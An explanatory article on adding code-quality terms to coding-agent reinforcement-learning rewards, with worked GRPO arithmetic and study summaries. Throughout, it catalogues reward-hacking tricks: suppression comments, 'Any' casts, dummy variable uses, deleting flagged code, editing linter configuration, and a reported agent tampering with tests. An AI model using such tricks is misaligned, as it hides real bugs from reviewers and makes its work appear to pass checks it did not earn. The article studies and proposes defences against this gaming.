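# Code-quality terms in coding-agent rewards and how they are gamed

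## How coding agents are rewarded and what tests leave out

A coding agent is a language model that reads a software repository, edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task, such as fixing a reported bug. Developers train these agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task several times, a program gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes the behaviour in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The reward usually comes from running tests, and *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward given only when every test passes "a standard recipe".

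Tests check what code does, but not whether the next programmer can follow it or how many places they will have to edit when a requirement changes. Some developers therefore add quality terms, which score how the code is written, to the reward. The part of the reward that depends on passing tests is the test reward.

### One training step

A training task often starts as a GitHub pull request, a proposed change linked to a bug report. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes separating the fix from the tests that came with it, restoring the repository to its state before the fix, and checking that the tests fail on the broken version and pass on the repaired one. The agent gets the problem description and the broken repository.

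*SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a full training recipe. The agent works inside a container, an isolated copy of the project's environment, with a shell, a file editor and a command for submitting its work. It has at most 150 turns. The agent makes four complete attempts, called rollouts, at each problem, and these usually differ because the model samples its words at random.

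When a rollout ends, the training software extracts the diff (the lines the agent added and removed), applies it to the original repository and runs two sets of tests. The "fail-to-pass" tests reproduce the bug. The "pass-to-pass" tests cover behaviour that worked before and should still work. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Song and colleagues instead gave 0.5 for a correct patch if the agent had run out of time or turns and the system had to submit it.

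The trainer now has four numbers and must turn them into a change in the model's weights. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. GRPO scores each rollout against the others on the same task. The result is the rollout's advantage:

advantage = (reward of this rollout − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

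Suppose two of the four rollouts pass. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each passing rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1, and each failing one gets (0 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = −1. The trainer assigns this advantage to every token (roughly, every word fragment) the model wrote during the rollout. It then adjusts the weights to make tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable.

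*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that if k of G rollouts pass, the standard deviation of their rewards is √(k(G − k)) ÷ G. A single pass among four therefore gets a normalized reward of about +1.73, and each of the three failures gets about −0.58. If all four pass or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and the group produces no update. If each rollout passes with probability p, the chance of such a group is p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of four, that is one in eight when the agent solves the task half the time and about two in three when it solves it 90% of the time. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that pass/fail rewards carry the strongest signal when about half the rollouts pass.

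Many trainers now change the formula slightly. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) dropped the division by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the two-of-four example become +0.5 and −0.5. Song and colleagues also dropped it and compared each rollout's reward with the mean of the other three, which gives +0.67 and −0.67. In all these variants, passing rollouts in a group still get the same advantage as each other.

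The method is effective at producing code that works. Reinforcement learning raised Song and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter agent from 57.8% to 61.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues. Kadam (2026) reports in *Beyond Passing Tests* that the leading system had reached 97% on the same benchmark by September 2026. Kadam points out that once nearly every model passes, the tests no longer show which model's code is better.

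### Two programs with the same reward

Take a task that asks for a function to price a delivery. One rollout submits this:

```python
BASE = {"standard": 5, "express": 12}

def shipping_cost(weight, speed, member):
    cost = BASE[speed] + 2 * weight
    if member:
        cost = cost * 0.9
    return cost
```

Another submits this:

```python
def shipping_cost(weight, speed, member):
    if speed == "standard":
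        if member:
            return (5 + 2 * weight) * 0.9
        else:
            return 5 + 2 * weight
    else:
        if speed == "express":
            if member:
                return (12 + 2 * weight) * 0.9
            else:
                return 12 + 2 * weight
        else:
            raise KeyError(speed)
```

The tests might check that a standard delivery of 10 kg costs 25, that an express one costs a member 28.8, and that an unknown speed raises an error. Both programs pass, but the nested one is harder to change. If the price per kilogram goes from 2 to 3, the short version needs one edit and the nested version needs four. A programmer who misses one of those four creates a bug for one class of customer. Adding an overnight service takes one new table entry in the short version, but another branch with two more copies of the formula in the nested version.

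More tests would not distinguish the two functions, because they return the same price for every order. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed, instead of all or nothing, would not help either, since both functions pass every test. If these were the two successes in the group of four, each would get an advantage of +1, and the update would reinforce the four copies of the formula as strongly as the lookup table. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identifies this gap in GRPO with pass/fail rewards, where the model gets no signal that favours a clean, targeted change over one with unnecessary or out-of-scope edits.

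A reward based only on tests still affects coding style. An extra exception handler that makes one more rollout in a hundred pass raises the average reward, and nothing in the reward penalizes the clutter. Extra code that helps even slightly with passing should therefore accumulate. This is an inference from how the reward works, but it is consistent with *Introducing SWE-1.5*, where Teo, Jha and colleagues complain that test-only rewards lead to verbose code with too many try-catch blocks.

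### What happened to projects that adopted an agent

The most careful study of real projects, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), estimated what happened to open-source repositories after they adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in coding agent.

To find adopters, He and colleagues searched GitHub for Cursor's configuration files, and took the first commit that touched such a file as the adoption date. They excluded toy projects by requiring at least ten stars, which left 806 repositories. For comparison, they chose 1,380 repositories that had not adopted Cursor but had the same main programming language and a similar history of activity over the preceding months. This difference-in-differences design compares the change in the adopters with the change in the comparison group over the same period, so that a trend affecting both groups cancels out. They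 fitted a statistical model to the months without Cursor, used it to predict how each adopter would have developed anyway, and subtracted the prediction from what happened. They measured code quality with SonarQube, a static-analysis tool, which inspects code without running it.

| Monthly outcome | Average change after adoption | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% | no |
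| Lines added | +28.6% | yes |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30.3% | yes |
| Code complexity | +41.6% | yes |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | no |

The averages don't show how the effects changed over time. Lines added rose three- to fivefold in the first month, but that gain was gone after two months, while the additional warnings and complexity stayed. Complexity here means cognitive complexity, which counts breaks in a function's linear flow and adds more for nested ones, so the second pricing function would score far worse than the first. He and colleagues also found that repositories with rising warnings or complexity added less code in the following month, which suggests that these problems slow later development.

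To separate worse code from more code, a second model accounts for the growth of the codebase. In this model, Cursor's effect on warnings disappears, but complexity is still about 9% higher than in comparable projects without Cursor. The 9% is the better estimate of how the character of the code changed, while the 41.6% is the total increase in complexity that maintainers had to deal with.

The study has important limits. A configuration file shows that someone tried Cursor but not how much of the code it wrote, although the quality effects were stronger in repositories where the people who edited those files made at least 80% of the commits. The data end in August 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Most importantly, developers used Cursor with models from several companies, so the study cannot show that test-only rewards caused the added complexity. The paper by He and colleagues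 offers this only as a possible explanation. Later evidence suggests that the problem has persisted in newer models. Kadam's review cites SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own code. The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as code in open-source Python projects.

### Adding quality terms

The obvious remedy is to pay for quality directly. In its general form the reward becomes

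reward = test reward + w₁ × q₁ + w₂ × q₂ + …

where each q is a quality score and each w is a weight that the developer chooses. A count of something bad, such as warnings, enters with a minus sign. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, surveyed more than 50 papers and found that fixed weighted sums like this are the common way of combining reward signals.

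Adding a single quality score between 0 and 1, with a weight of 0.2, changes the rewards in the group of four. If the short pricing function scores 0.9, the nested one 0.4, and the two failing rollouts 0.5 each, the rewards become 1.18, 1.08, 0.1 and 0.1, and the advantages are about +1.09, +0.90, −1.00 and −1.00. The update still reinforces both working programs over both broken ones, but it now reinforces the short one slightly more than the nested one.

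Four quality terms recur in the work on coding agents:

- Linter findings. A linter is a program that reads code without running it and reports likely faults and breaches of style rules. The reward goes up as the number of reports goes down.
- Diff size. The reward charges for changed lines, in order to discourage the agent from rewriting code that had nothing to do with the task.
- Complexity. The reward charges for branching and nesting, or for long functions.
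- Judge rating. A second language model, the model judge, reads the code and grades it, often against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria.

Commercial developers already use rewards like this. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which passing all the tests carries the most weight. The reward also deducts points for faults such as repeated text and malformed tool calls, and a model judge scores the agent's working process against a rubric. KAT-Coder's developers train with PPO, which uses a second network to estimate the expected reward, whereas GRPO compares rollouts within a group. Adding terms to the reward therefore does not depend on GRPO. Cursor also gave its own model additional rewards for coding style and communication, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

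With GRPO, however, an additional term can have far more influence than its weight suggests. Suppose all four rollouts in a group pass the tests and three have identical quality scores, while the fourth scores 0.01 higher. On tests alone, this group would produce no update. With the quality term, the group's standard deviation is tiny but no longer zero, and GRPO divides by it, which gives the fourth rollout an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. One working program among three broken ones would produce the same advantages. Cursor's developers left out the division for this reason. Strong agents produce many all-pass groups, and in those groups the model learns only from the quality terms.

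### Proxies, gaming and kinds of evidence

Training can't directly measure how easy code is to change, so each quality term measures a proxy, something that usually goes along with it. Gaming, also called reward hacking, means raising the reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. The model doesn't have to intend it. If a rollout happens to contain a trick that raises the score, the rollout's advantage goes up and the update makes the trick more common.

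Tests are proxies too, and agents game them. The Qwen Team found its agent looking up the original fix online and tampering with the tests. After the team filtered its training tasks and began monitoring the agent's behaviour, the share of benchmark tasks that the agent solved by such shortcuts fell from 28.57% to 0.56%. The team still argues that reward hacking is inevitable when an agent is continually optimised towards an imperfect objective, and that any fixed reward will fail as the agent improves.

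Quality terms look easier to game than tests. An agent has to make the program behave correctly to pass a sound test, but it can reduce the number of linter warnings without fixing the code, by adding a comment that tells the linter to ignore the line. Kadam's review of 628 studies concludes that optimising a single automated quality signal invites gaming. Its examples include models that learned to write trivial code under reinforcement learning.

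Reports of gaming provide three grades of evidence. The strongest is gaming observed during training, where researchers put a term in the reward, watched the score rise, and found that the code had not improved. Even when a problem appears during training, its cause can be uncertain. Cursor's developers noticed during training that their model had begun to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments, but this counts as gaming only if some part of the reward favored it.

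Behaviour observed in deployed agents is weaker evidence. If such an agent silences warnings instead of fixing them, a reward for fewer warnings would probably reinforce the habit. But the agent may have learned it by imitating human programmers, and outsiders rarely know which rewards a company used in training.

The weakest grade of evidence is a flaw that follows from how a score is defined. For example, no one needs to train a model to see that an ignore comment lowers a warning count. This proves that the loophole exists, but not that an agent will exploit it. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that turns up in some rollout, and the model may never try the trick.

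## Rewards for clean linter and type-checker output

Linter findings are the easiest quality term to add because the tools already exist and need neither tests nor a reference solution. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, ran a set of these tools on every rollout in well under a second. Developers can add type-checker output to the same term. A type checker tests whether values fit their declared types without running the code. It would report, for example, an attempt to divide text by a number.

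### What the tools report

The following function computes the average weight of a list of parcels:

```python
import math

def average_weight(parcels):
    total = 0.0
    for parcel in parcels:
        total += parcel["weight"]
    try:
        return total / len(parcels)
    except:
        return None
```

Pylint, a linter for Python, reports four findings here. The code imports the `math` module but never uses it. The bare `except:` catches every error, though the programmer probably meant to handle only an empty list. As a result, if a caller passes a generator, which has no length, the function returns `None` instead of raising an error, and the mistake shows up somewhere else. The other two findings are missing docstrings, the short descriptions at the top of a file or function. MyPy, a type checker, adds a fifth finding if the developer has set it to require annotations, because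 the function doesn't declare the types of its argument and result.

A reward that counts all linter findings equally mostly rewards style, because few findings point to bugs. In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) ran Pylint on 65,663 Python programs that 73 models had written for contest-style problems. On the easy problems, OpenAI's o3 averaged 6.4 findings per program, of which 5.8 were convention violations and only 0.06 were errors.

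### Turning findings into a score

The simplest rule is all or nothing. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, used it in a system they named REAL. For maintainability, a program scores 1 if MyPy reports nothing and 0 otherwise. `average_weight` scores 0. Suppose the model changes the line that defines the function to this:

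```python
def average_weight(parcels: list[dict[str, float]]) -> float | None:
```

The score rises to 1 even though the unused import and the bare `except` remain, because MyPy checks for neither. The rule also gives no partial credit, so a program with one finding gets 0, the same as a program with thirty.

Robeyns and Aitchison wanted a graded score. Their library combines Pylint, MyPy and other analyzers, and assigns each finding a severity with a weight: 0.5 for "info", 1 for low, 2.5 for medium, 5 for high and 10 for critical. If W is the sum of the weights, then

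quality score = 1 ÷ (1 + W)

Suppose the library rates the bare `except` as medium, the unused import and the missing annotations as low, and the function's missing docstring as info (ignoring the file's docstring). Then W = 2.5 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 5, and the score is 1 ÷ 6, or about 0.17. Fixing the bare `except` first lowers W to 2.5 and raises the score to 0.29, a gain of 0.12. If the missing docstring is the only finding left, W is 0.5 and the score is 0.67, so adding the docstring raises the score to 1, a gain of 0.33. Fixing the trivial finding last therefore raises the score almost three times as much as fixing the real bug first. This partly undoes the severity weights, and it happens because the score rises fastest when the code is nearly clean.

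Pylint also computes a score, which by default is 10 minus ten times the number of findings per statement, with each error counting as five findings. `average_weight` has four findings in nine statements, so it gets 10 − 10 × 4 ÷ 9, or about 5.6. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) divided this score by ten and used it as a reward. They computed it only for programs that parsed, because Pylint's results are unreliable on code with broken syntax. They also kept the Pylint version and rules the same throughout training so that the same program would always earn the same reward.

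All three scores apply to the whole program, so under GRPO every token in the rollout gets the same advantage. In *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026) instead traced each finding of Ruff, another Python linter, to the tokens that caused it. In `average_weight`, this would penalize `import math` and `except:` but not the loop. They gave the linter a weight of 0.1 and the tests 0.7.

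Program length affects all of these scores. A raw count goes down when the program gets shorter, while a count per statement goes down when clean statements are added. Nine more harmless statements would raise the Pylint score of `average_weight` from 5.6 to 7.8 without removing any findings. In the data that Huang and colleagues collected, o3's code was worse on hard problems than on easy ones by raw count, with 9.6 findings per program against 6.4, but better per 100 lines, with 26 findings against 52, because its programs for hard problems were three times as long.

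### What training on MyPy achieved

The fullest experiment is REAL, in which Yao and colleagues used PPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They trained the models on 2,038 algorithmic problems and tested them on 519 others, a set they call APPS+. The reward was a weighted average of the MyPy score and the share of tests passed, or −1 if the program would not run.

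For comparison they also asked the untrained model for maintainable code, and fine-tuned it on clean solutions. In an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributed, they ran the same training with only one of the two rewards. These are the results for the 7B model:

| 7B model on APPS+ | Correct | Clean | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
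| Prompt asking for maintainable code | 56.5% | 23.1% | 16.0% |
| Fine-tuning on clean solutions | 52.6% | 86.9% | 46.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, MyPy only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, both rewards | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

Training on tests alone made the code correct more often but no cleaner. Adding the MyPy term raised the share of clean programs from 15% to 92% without reducing correctness at this size. The share of programs that were both correct and clean rose from 10.8% to 62.0%.

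The second half of REAL concerns security, and its quality term comes from a program analysis that Yao and colleagues wrote themselves. On a set of database tasks, training the 7B model on tests alone raised correctness from 65% to 87% but cut the share of programs without a detected vulnerability from 88% to 6%. Inserting the user's text directly into a database query is an easy way to pass a test, but it allows injection attacks. With both the test and security rewards, no program had a detected vulnerability and 86% were correct. In one example that Yao and colleagues followed through training, the model learned to write safe queries before it learned to write correct ones.

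The maintainability result is limited to short exercises whose solutions average about 150 tokens, so nobody had to change anyone else's code. MyPy also supplied both the reward and the outcome measure. A model could remove a whole class of findings by learning to annotate every function. Fine-tuning on clean examples got most of the way to the same clean share, which suggests that this habit is easy to learn. Annotations are useful to the next programmer, but the clean share alone can't distinguish accurate annotations from empty ones. Kadam found a similar limit when re-testing many techniques. Feeding analyzer findings back to a model beat best-of-n sampling (drawing several programs and keeping the best) only on the analyzer's own counts.

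### When the quality term is the only reward

After training with the MyPy reward alone, 99.8% of the smallest model's programs were clean, but only 4.4% were correct, down from 19.7% before training. The larger models lost far less, about three percentage points at 3B and two and a half at 7B. In earlier runs on a security dataset, Yao and colleagues rewarded only cleanliness, and the model produced empty code or nothing but comments. This is the clearest case of gaming a static-analysis reward during training, and it led them to put tests back into the reward. With tests included, the weight given to each term determines whether a clean program that fails can still outscore an untidy one that works.

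In *Improving Small Language Models for Code Generation with Reinforcement Learning*, Skopin and Kotelnikov (2026) trained two models of about a billion parameters or less on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. When Ruff penalties were the only reward, the models tended to write shorter programs with fewer Ruff findings, but correctness did not reliably improve. A combined reward reduced this problem and raised the share of solved exercises by up to 13 percentage points. Shorter code is often better, but a linter score rises equally whether the model removes clutter or part of the solution. Huang and colleagues similarly note that incorrect programs can look short and simple because a branch or an operation is missing.

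Ouyang and colleagues report a result that seems to contradict all this. They trained two diffusion language models, which write a program by filling in masked text over several passes instead of working from left to right. One of them, DiffuCoder, solved more problems when the Pylint score was its only reward than when it was rewarded for passing tests: 67.1% against 53.9% on HumanEval, another set of short exercises, and 15.5% against 14.9% on harder contest problems. The difference was small for the other model. Ouyang and colleagues attribute the gain to the difficulty of the training problems. Nearly every rollout failed its tests, so the test reward was almost always 0 and gave the model little to learn from, while the Pylint score still varied.

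That is plausible, but Pylint may explain less of the gain. A reward that only checked whether the output contained any code took DiffuCoder to 65.2% on HumanEval, nearly as high. Much of that gain could come from learning to produce well-formed answers. The absence of a collapse also doesn't refute Yao and colleagues, whose own 7B model kept most of its correctness under a quality-only reward. A plausible explanation is that a small model that seldom solves the task finds trivial clean programs much more often than good ones, while a larger model does not.

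The experiment with per-token penalties is less conclusive. Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on MBPP from 46.0% to 65.3%, but they changed several rewards at once and did not test the linter term separately. They leave such ablations to future work.

### A check by human readers

Robeyns and Aitchison trained three small models with GRPO on 200 Python problems. They generated the problems with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro because they found the usual benchmarks too simple to show differences in quality. Each problem included a clumsy starting program for the model to improve. The quality score made up 50% of the reward, the share of tests passed 30%, and correct formatting of the answer 20%. They also did control runs without the quality score.

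| Model | Quality score, without → with quality term | Tests passed, without → with quality term |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 → 0.878 | 56.7% → 69.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 → 0.894 | 60.1% → 60.9% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 → 0.864 | 30.5% → 21.7% |

Robeyns and Aitchison conclude that correctness did not fall. That holds for Qwen and Llama, but OLMo failed more than a quarter of the tests it would otherwise have passed. Runs this small are noisy, so neither Qwen's gain nor OLMo's loss is strong evidence. Still, the weakest model lost the most correctness, as in REAL.

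To check for gaming, they asked readers to pick the higher-quality solution from pairs written by the two Qwen models, unlabeled and in random order. The readers chose the quality-trained model's code in 78.6% of 159 pairs (95% confidence interval 71.6% to 84.3%). This is better evidence than any linter score because the readers did not use the linter. In one published pair, they had clear reasons to prefer the quality-trained version, which has no stray import, declares its types and handles the empty list at the start.

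But the readers only looked at the code and weren't asked to modify it, and type annotations make a good impression whether or not they are correct. In another published sample from the quality-trained model, a function annotated as returning an integer returns the text "Overflow" when the result is too large. The code also imports `math` without using it. A quick reader could easily miss both problems. MyPy and Pylint would report them, so the sample fails to earn the reward rather than gaming it.

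### Deleting the code that causes the warning

A linter has nothing to report about code that no longer exists. Suppose a programmer forgot to import the function `log_refund`:

```python
def refund(order):
    amount = order["total"] - order["fee"]
    log_refund(order["id"], amount)
    return amount
```

Ruff reports an undefined name. The right repair is to add the import, but this also clears the finding:

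```python
def refund(order):
    return order["total"] - order["fee"]
```

If the tests check only the amount, they pass even though the company no longer has a record of its refunds. A cruder agent could replace the whole function body with `return 0`.

The evidence for the crude version is of the strongest grade, gaming observed during training, because REAL's early runs produced empty programs. A test reward removes the incentive, since an empty program fails the tests. The penalty of −1 for code that doesn't run would not be enough by itself, because an empty Python file runs without error. No training run has shown a linter reward leading a model to remove behaviour that no test covers. The case for that rests on how the two scores work, since removing such code raises the linter's score and leaves the test reward unchanged.

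### The type Any and casts

Python's type `Any` switches off checking for a value. In the first version below, MyPy reports that a parcel has no attribute `wieght`. In the second it reports nothing:

```python
def add_surcharge(parcel: Parcel) -> None:
    parcel.price += parcel.wieght * 2
```

```python
def add_surcharge(parcel: Any) -> None:
    parcel.price += parcel.wieght * 2
```

The misspelling is still there, and the function will crash the first time someone calls it. A cast does the same for a single expression. In `cast(Any, parcel).wieght`, the cast makes the type checker treat `parcel` as `Any` but has no effect at runtime.

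REAL's reward would accept either trick unless the developer had configured MyPy to forbid it. *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) provides evidence that deployed agents have this habit. It compares 545 type-related pull requests by five coding agents with 269 by humans, all in TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript whose `any` corresponds to Python's `Any`. The agents added `any` an average of 2.16 times per pull request, and the humans 0.24 times. The agents also more often used type assertions, which are TypeScript's casts, and a mark that tells the checker to assume a value is not missing.

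It is hard to say how far this shows evasion. The counts are per pull request, not per line, so if the agents made larger changes, that would explain part of the gap. The agents also used more of TypeScript's other type features, including harmless ones, and GitHub Copilot removed more `any`s than it added. The data from Lee and colleagues do establish that current agents write `any` often enough that a reward for fewer type errors could reinforce the habit.

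### Dummy uses and empty docstrings

An unused variable is sometimes the trace of a bug. Here the programmer looked up the tax rate and forgot to apply it:

```python
def quote(order, country):
    rate = tax_rate(country)
    return order.total
```

Ruff reports that nothing uses `rate`. One added line clears the finding and leaves the customer's quote without tax:

```python
def quote(order, country):
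    rate = tax_rate(country)
    _ = rate
    return order.total
```

This is worse than leaving the warning alone, since the warning was the only visible sign of the mistake.

One of the programs that Robeyns and Aitchison print may contain a dummy use. The task is to choose a sorting method. The model trained without the quality term imports `hashlib`, a module for computing digital fingerprints of data, and never uses it. The quality-trained model also imports `hashlib`, but it stores a fingerprint of the input in a variable that it never uses, so the import counts as used. This would be a clumsy way to game the reward, because Pylint reports the unused variable, and Bandit, a security checker in the same library, reports the outdated fingerprint method, MD5, as weak. The model may instead have kept code it was given, since another problem in the dataset comes with a starting program full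 of pointless `hashlib` calls. Robeyns and Aitchison do not describe the sample as gaming, and on this evidence dummy uses belong in the weakest grade, a loophole that follows from the rule.

Docstrings invite something similar, because a linter can check that a docstring exists but not whether it tells the reader anything. Take this function:

```python
def apply_rate(total, rate):
    return total * (1 - rate)
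```

Pylint reports a missing docstring. This version satisfies the rule:

```python
def apply_rate(total, rate):
    """Apply the rate to the total and return the result."""
    return total * (1 - rate)
```

The reader still doesn't know that the rate is a discount, or that 20% has to be written as 0.2. Again, the only evidence is the rule's definition. The published samples from the quality-trained Qwen model contain no docstrings, even though missing docstrings were among the findings that lowered its score.

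### Suppression comments and configuration

The most direct way to get rid of a finding is an ignore comment, also called a suppression comment. In `average_weight` the change takes a few characters:

```python
    except:
        return None
```

```python
    except:  # noqa: E722
        return None
```

Ruff reports a bare `except` as E722. A single `# ruff: noqa` comment at the top of a file exempts the whole file from Ruff's checks. The comment `# type: ignore` suppresses MyPy errors.

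None of these training studies reports a model that learned to write suppression comments, so the evidence for this loophole is of the weakest grade. Data on how often agents add `noqa` or `type: ignore` in real projects would help. The TypeScript counts are similar, but they cover a different way of avoiding the checker.

The training studies don't mention suppression comments, but that is not very reassuring. In REAL, the model wrote a short program in one go without seeing any MyPy output, so it would have had to add a suppression comment before it knew there was a finding. A coding agent in a repository can run the linter itself, read the line number and the rule's code, and look at how the project's programmers have silenced the same rule elsewhere. Its rollouts should therefore contain suppressions much more often.

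A coding agent can also edit the file in which the project configures its tools. Before:

```toml
[tool.ruff.lint]
select = ["E", "F"]
```

After:

```toml
[tool.ruff.lint]
select = ["E", "F"]
ignore = ["E722", "F401"]
```

The added line turns off the rules on bare `except` and unused imports for the whole project. It raises the reward only if the trainer runs Ruff with the settings the agent left behind. The experiments with standalone programs could not have shown this behaviour because those tasks had no configuration to edit. The closest observed behaviour is the Qwen Team's agent tampering with tests, which also changes the check rather than the code.

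### Closing the loopholes

The obvious first fix is to ignore suppression comments. Ruff and the security scanner Semgrep both have an option for this. For tools that lack one, the trainer can check a copy of the code with the comments removed. The bare `except` then receives the same penalty with or without its `noqa`. Developers sometimes forget this step. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) describes a Cisco tool that runs Semgrep without the option, so appending `# nosemgrep` to a dangerous line removes it from the report.

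Older repositories contain many suppressions from before the agent's change, and a trainer who ignores all suppressions brings those old findings back. If the score were a simple count, the old findings would cancel out when comparing rollouts on the same task. Under 1 ÷ (1 + W), they do not cancel out and instead shrink the effect of each change. With W at 100, removing a low-severity finding raises the score by 0.0001. It is better to also run the tool on the original repository and score only the findings that the agent added or removed.

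Configuration is easier to protect. The trainer can keep a copy of the settings outside the agent's reach and use it for every rollout, much as Ouyang and colleagues kept their version and rules fixed. A copy taken from the project's original commit preserves the project's conventions, such as a longer line limit, better than a universal rule set would. If a task legitimately asks for a configuration change, it may be simplest to drop the linter term for that task.

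The third repair leaves suppressions in force but penalizes each new one. With the severity weights of Robeyns and Aitchison, a flat penalty of 1 per comment would still reward silencing the bare `except`, whose weight in the example was 2.5. A comment that exempts a whole file would also receive the same penalty as a comment on a single line. The trainer can avoid both problems by running the linter twice, once with suppressions in force and once without, and penalizing every finding that appears only in the second run. If the penalty equals the finding's weight, though, the result is the same as in the first repair, where the linter ignores new suppressions. The two repairs differ only if the penalty is lower or higher than that weight.

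These fixes do not prevent the other tricks. Explicit uses of `Any` are easy to find because MyPy and Ruff both have optional rules against them, and a trainer can also count casts. But a dummy use or an empty docstring is ordinary code, and no linter setting will distinguish it from a genuine one.

### Suppressions that are correct

Programmers object, with good reason, that some findings are false alarms and that a suppression comment is then the right answer. Suppose a shipping program contains this line:

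```python
import shipping.carriers  # noqa: F401
```

Nothing refers to `shipping.carriers` by name, so Ruff would report an unused import. But importing the module runs its code, which registers every carrier with the rest of the program, so deleting the line would break the shop. The comment is correct, and it also helps keep the next programmer from removing the import.

Some systems suppress certain warnings by design. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that classifies each SonarQube warning as a true or false alarm, then repairs the code if the alarm is true and suppresses the warning if it is false. Its instructions favour a suppression comment on a single line over an annotation that might cover a whole class and hide warnings about code added later.

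The objection is weaker against a reward than against a ban. If every good solution to a task needs the same suppression, every good rollout gets the same penalty, and their relative scores barely change. The harm comes when an agent avoids the penalty in one rollout, for example by writing `_ = shipping.carriers` under the import, which counts as a use. That rollout would score higher than the one with the honest comment, and training would reinforce a line that is more confusing and harder to detect. Lowering the penalty for suppressions would remove the advantage of the dummy use, but it would also weaken the deterrent against silencing real bugs.

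Changing the size of the penalty does not resolve this, because linter output does not distinguish false alarms from real problems. A trainer can leave rules with frequent false alarms out of the reward, and have a person or a second model review the new suppressions that remain. The agent in training should not do this review itself. If it can cancel the penalty by calling a warning a false alarm, the reward will encourage it to do so whether or not that is true.

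## Rewards for small diffs

A diff term penalizes the agent according to how much existing code it changed to complete the task. The penalty is mainly meant to help the reviewer, the programmer who reads a change before it enters the project. Under Google's *Small CLs* guidelines (a CL, or changelist, is one proposed change), about 100 lines is usually a reasonable size, 1,000 is usually too large, and reviewers may reject a change for its size alone. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) cites earlier research in which larger changes took longer to review and the size of a change predicted defects.

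Agents' pull requests follow the same pattern. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that unmerged ones tended to be larger and to touch more files. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites an analysis that found larger pull requests were less likely to be merged for every agent it covered. This doesn't prove that size caused the rejections, because hard tasks need larger changes and agents probably fail them more often.

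### Measuring over-editing

A raw count of changed lines can't separate a wasteful patch from a big task. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, got around this by taking correct functions and breaking them on purpose. The smallest repair is then known, since it only has to undo the damage, and they could measure over-editing, which means changing more code than a correct fix needs. Their measure is

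d(X, Y) = token edits that turn X into Y ÷ number of tokens in the longer of the two

excess = d(model's version, broken version) − d(reference fix, broken version)

A token here is a name, number, operator or punctuation mark in the Python code, and an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. Comments and formatting don't count. The following function has a one-token bug, because a parcel exactly at the limit should count as heavy and `>` should therefore be `>=`:

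```python
def heavy_parcels(parcels, limit):
    heavy = []
    for p in parcels:
        if p.weight > limit:
            heavy.append(p)
    return heavy
```

The body has 24 tokens and the reference fix replaces one, so its distance is 1 ÷ 24, or 0.042. Suppose a model makes the same repair but also adds a guard at the top:

```python
    if not parcels:
        return []
```

The guard for an empty list is unnecessary because the loop would return an empty list anyway. It adds seven tokens, bringing the total to eight edits in a body of 31 tokens, a distance of 0.258. The excess is 0.258 − 0.042 = 0.216. In a function of 110 tokens, the benchmark average, the same guard would add only about 0.06.

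### How much models over-edit

Zhu and colleagues introduced bugs into 400 functions from BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks with tests. They used a program to make one or two small changes to each function, such as flipping a comparison or shifting a range by one, and kept the function only if it then failed its tests. Half of the reference fixes change a single token, and none changes more than two lines.

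In one of these tasks, a one-line correction passes all five tests. GPT-5.4 passed the same tests but deleted five lines and inserted 60 to validate the input, convert data types, mask missing values and resample a curve. The models that made the smallest edits inserted a median of two lines. Across the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 repaired 91.8% of the functions with an average excess of 0.070, while GPT-5.5 repaired 80.8% with an average excess of 0.299.

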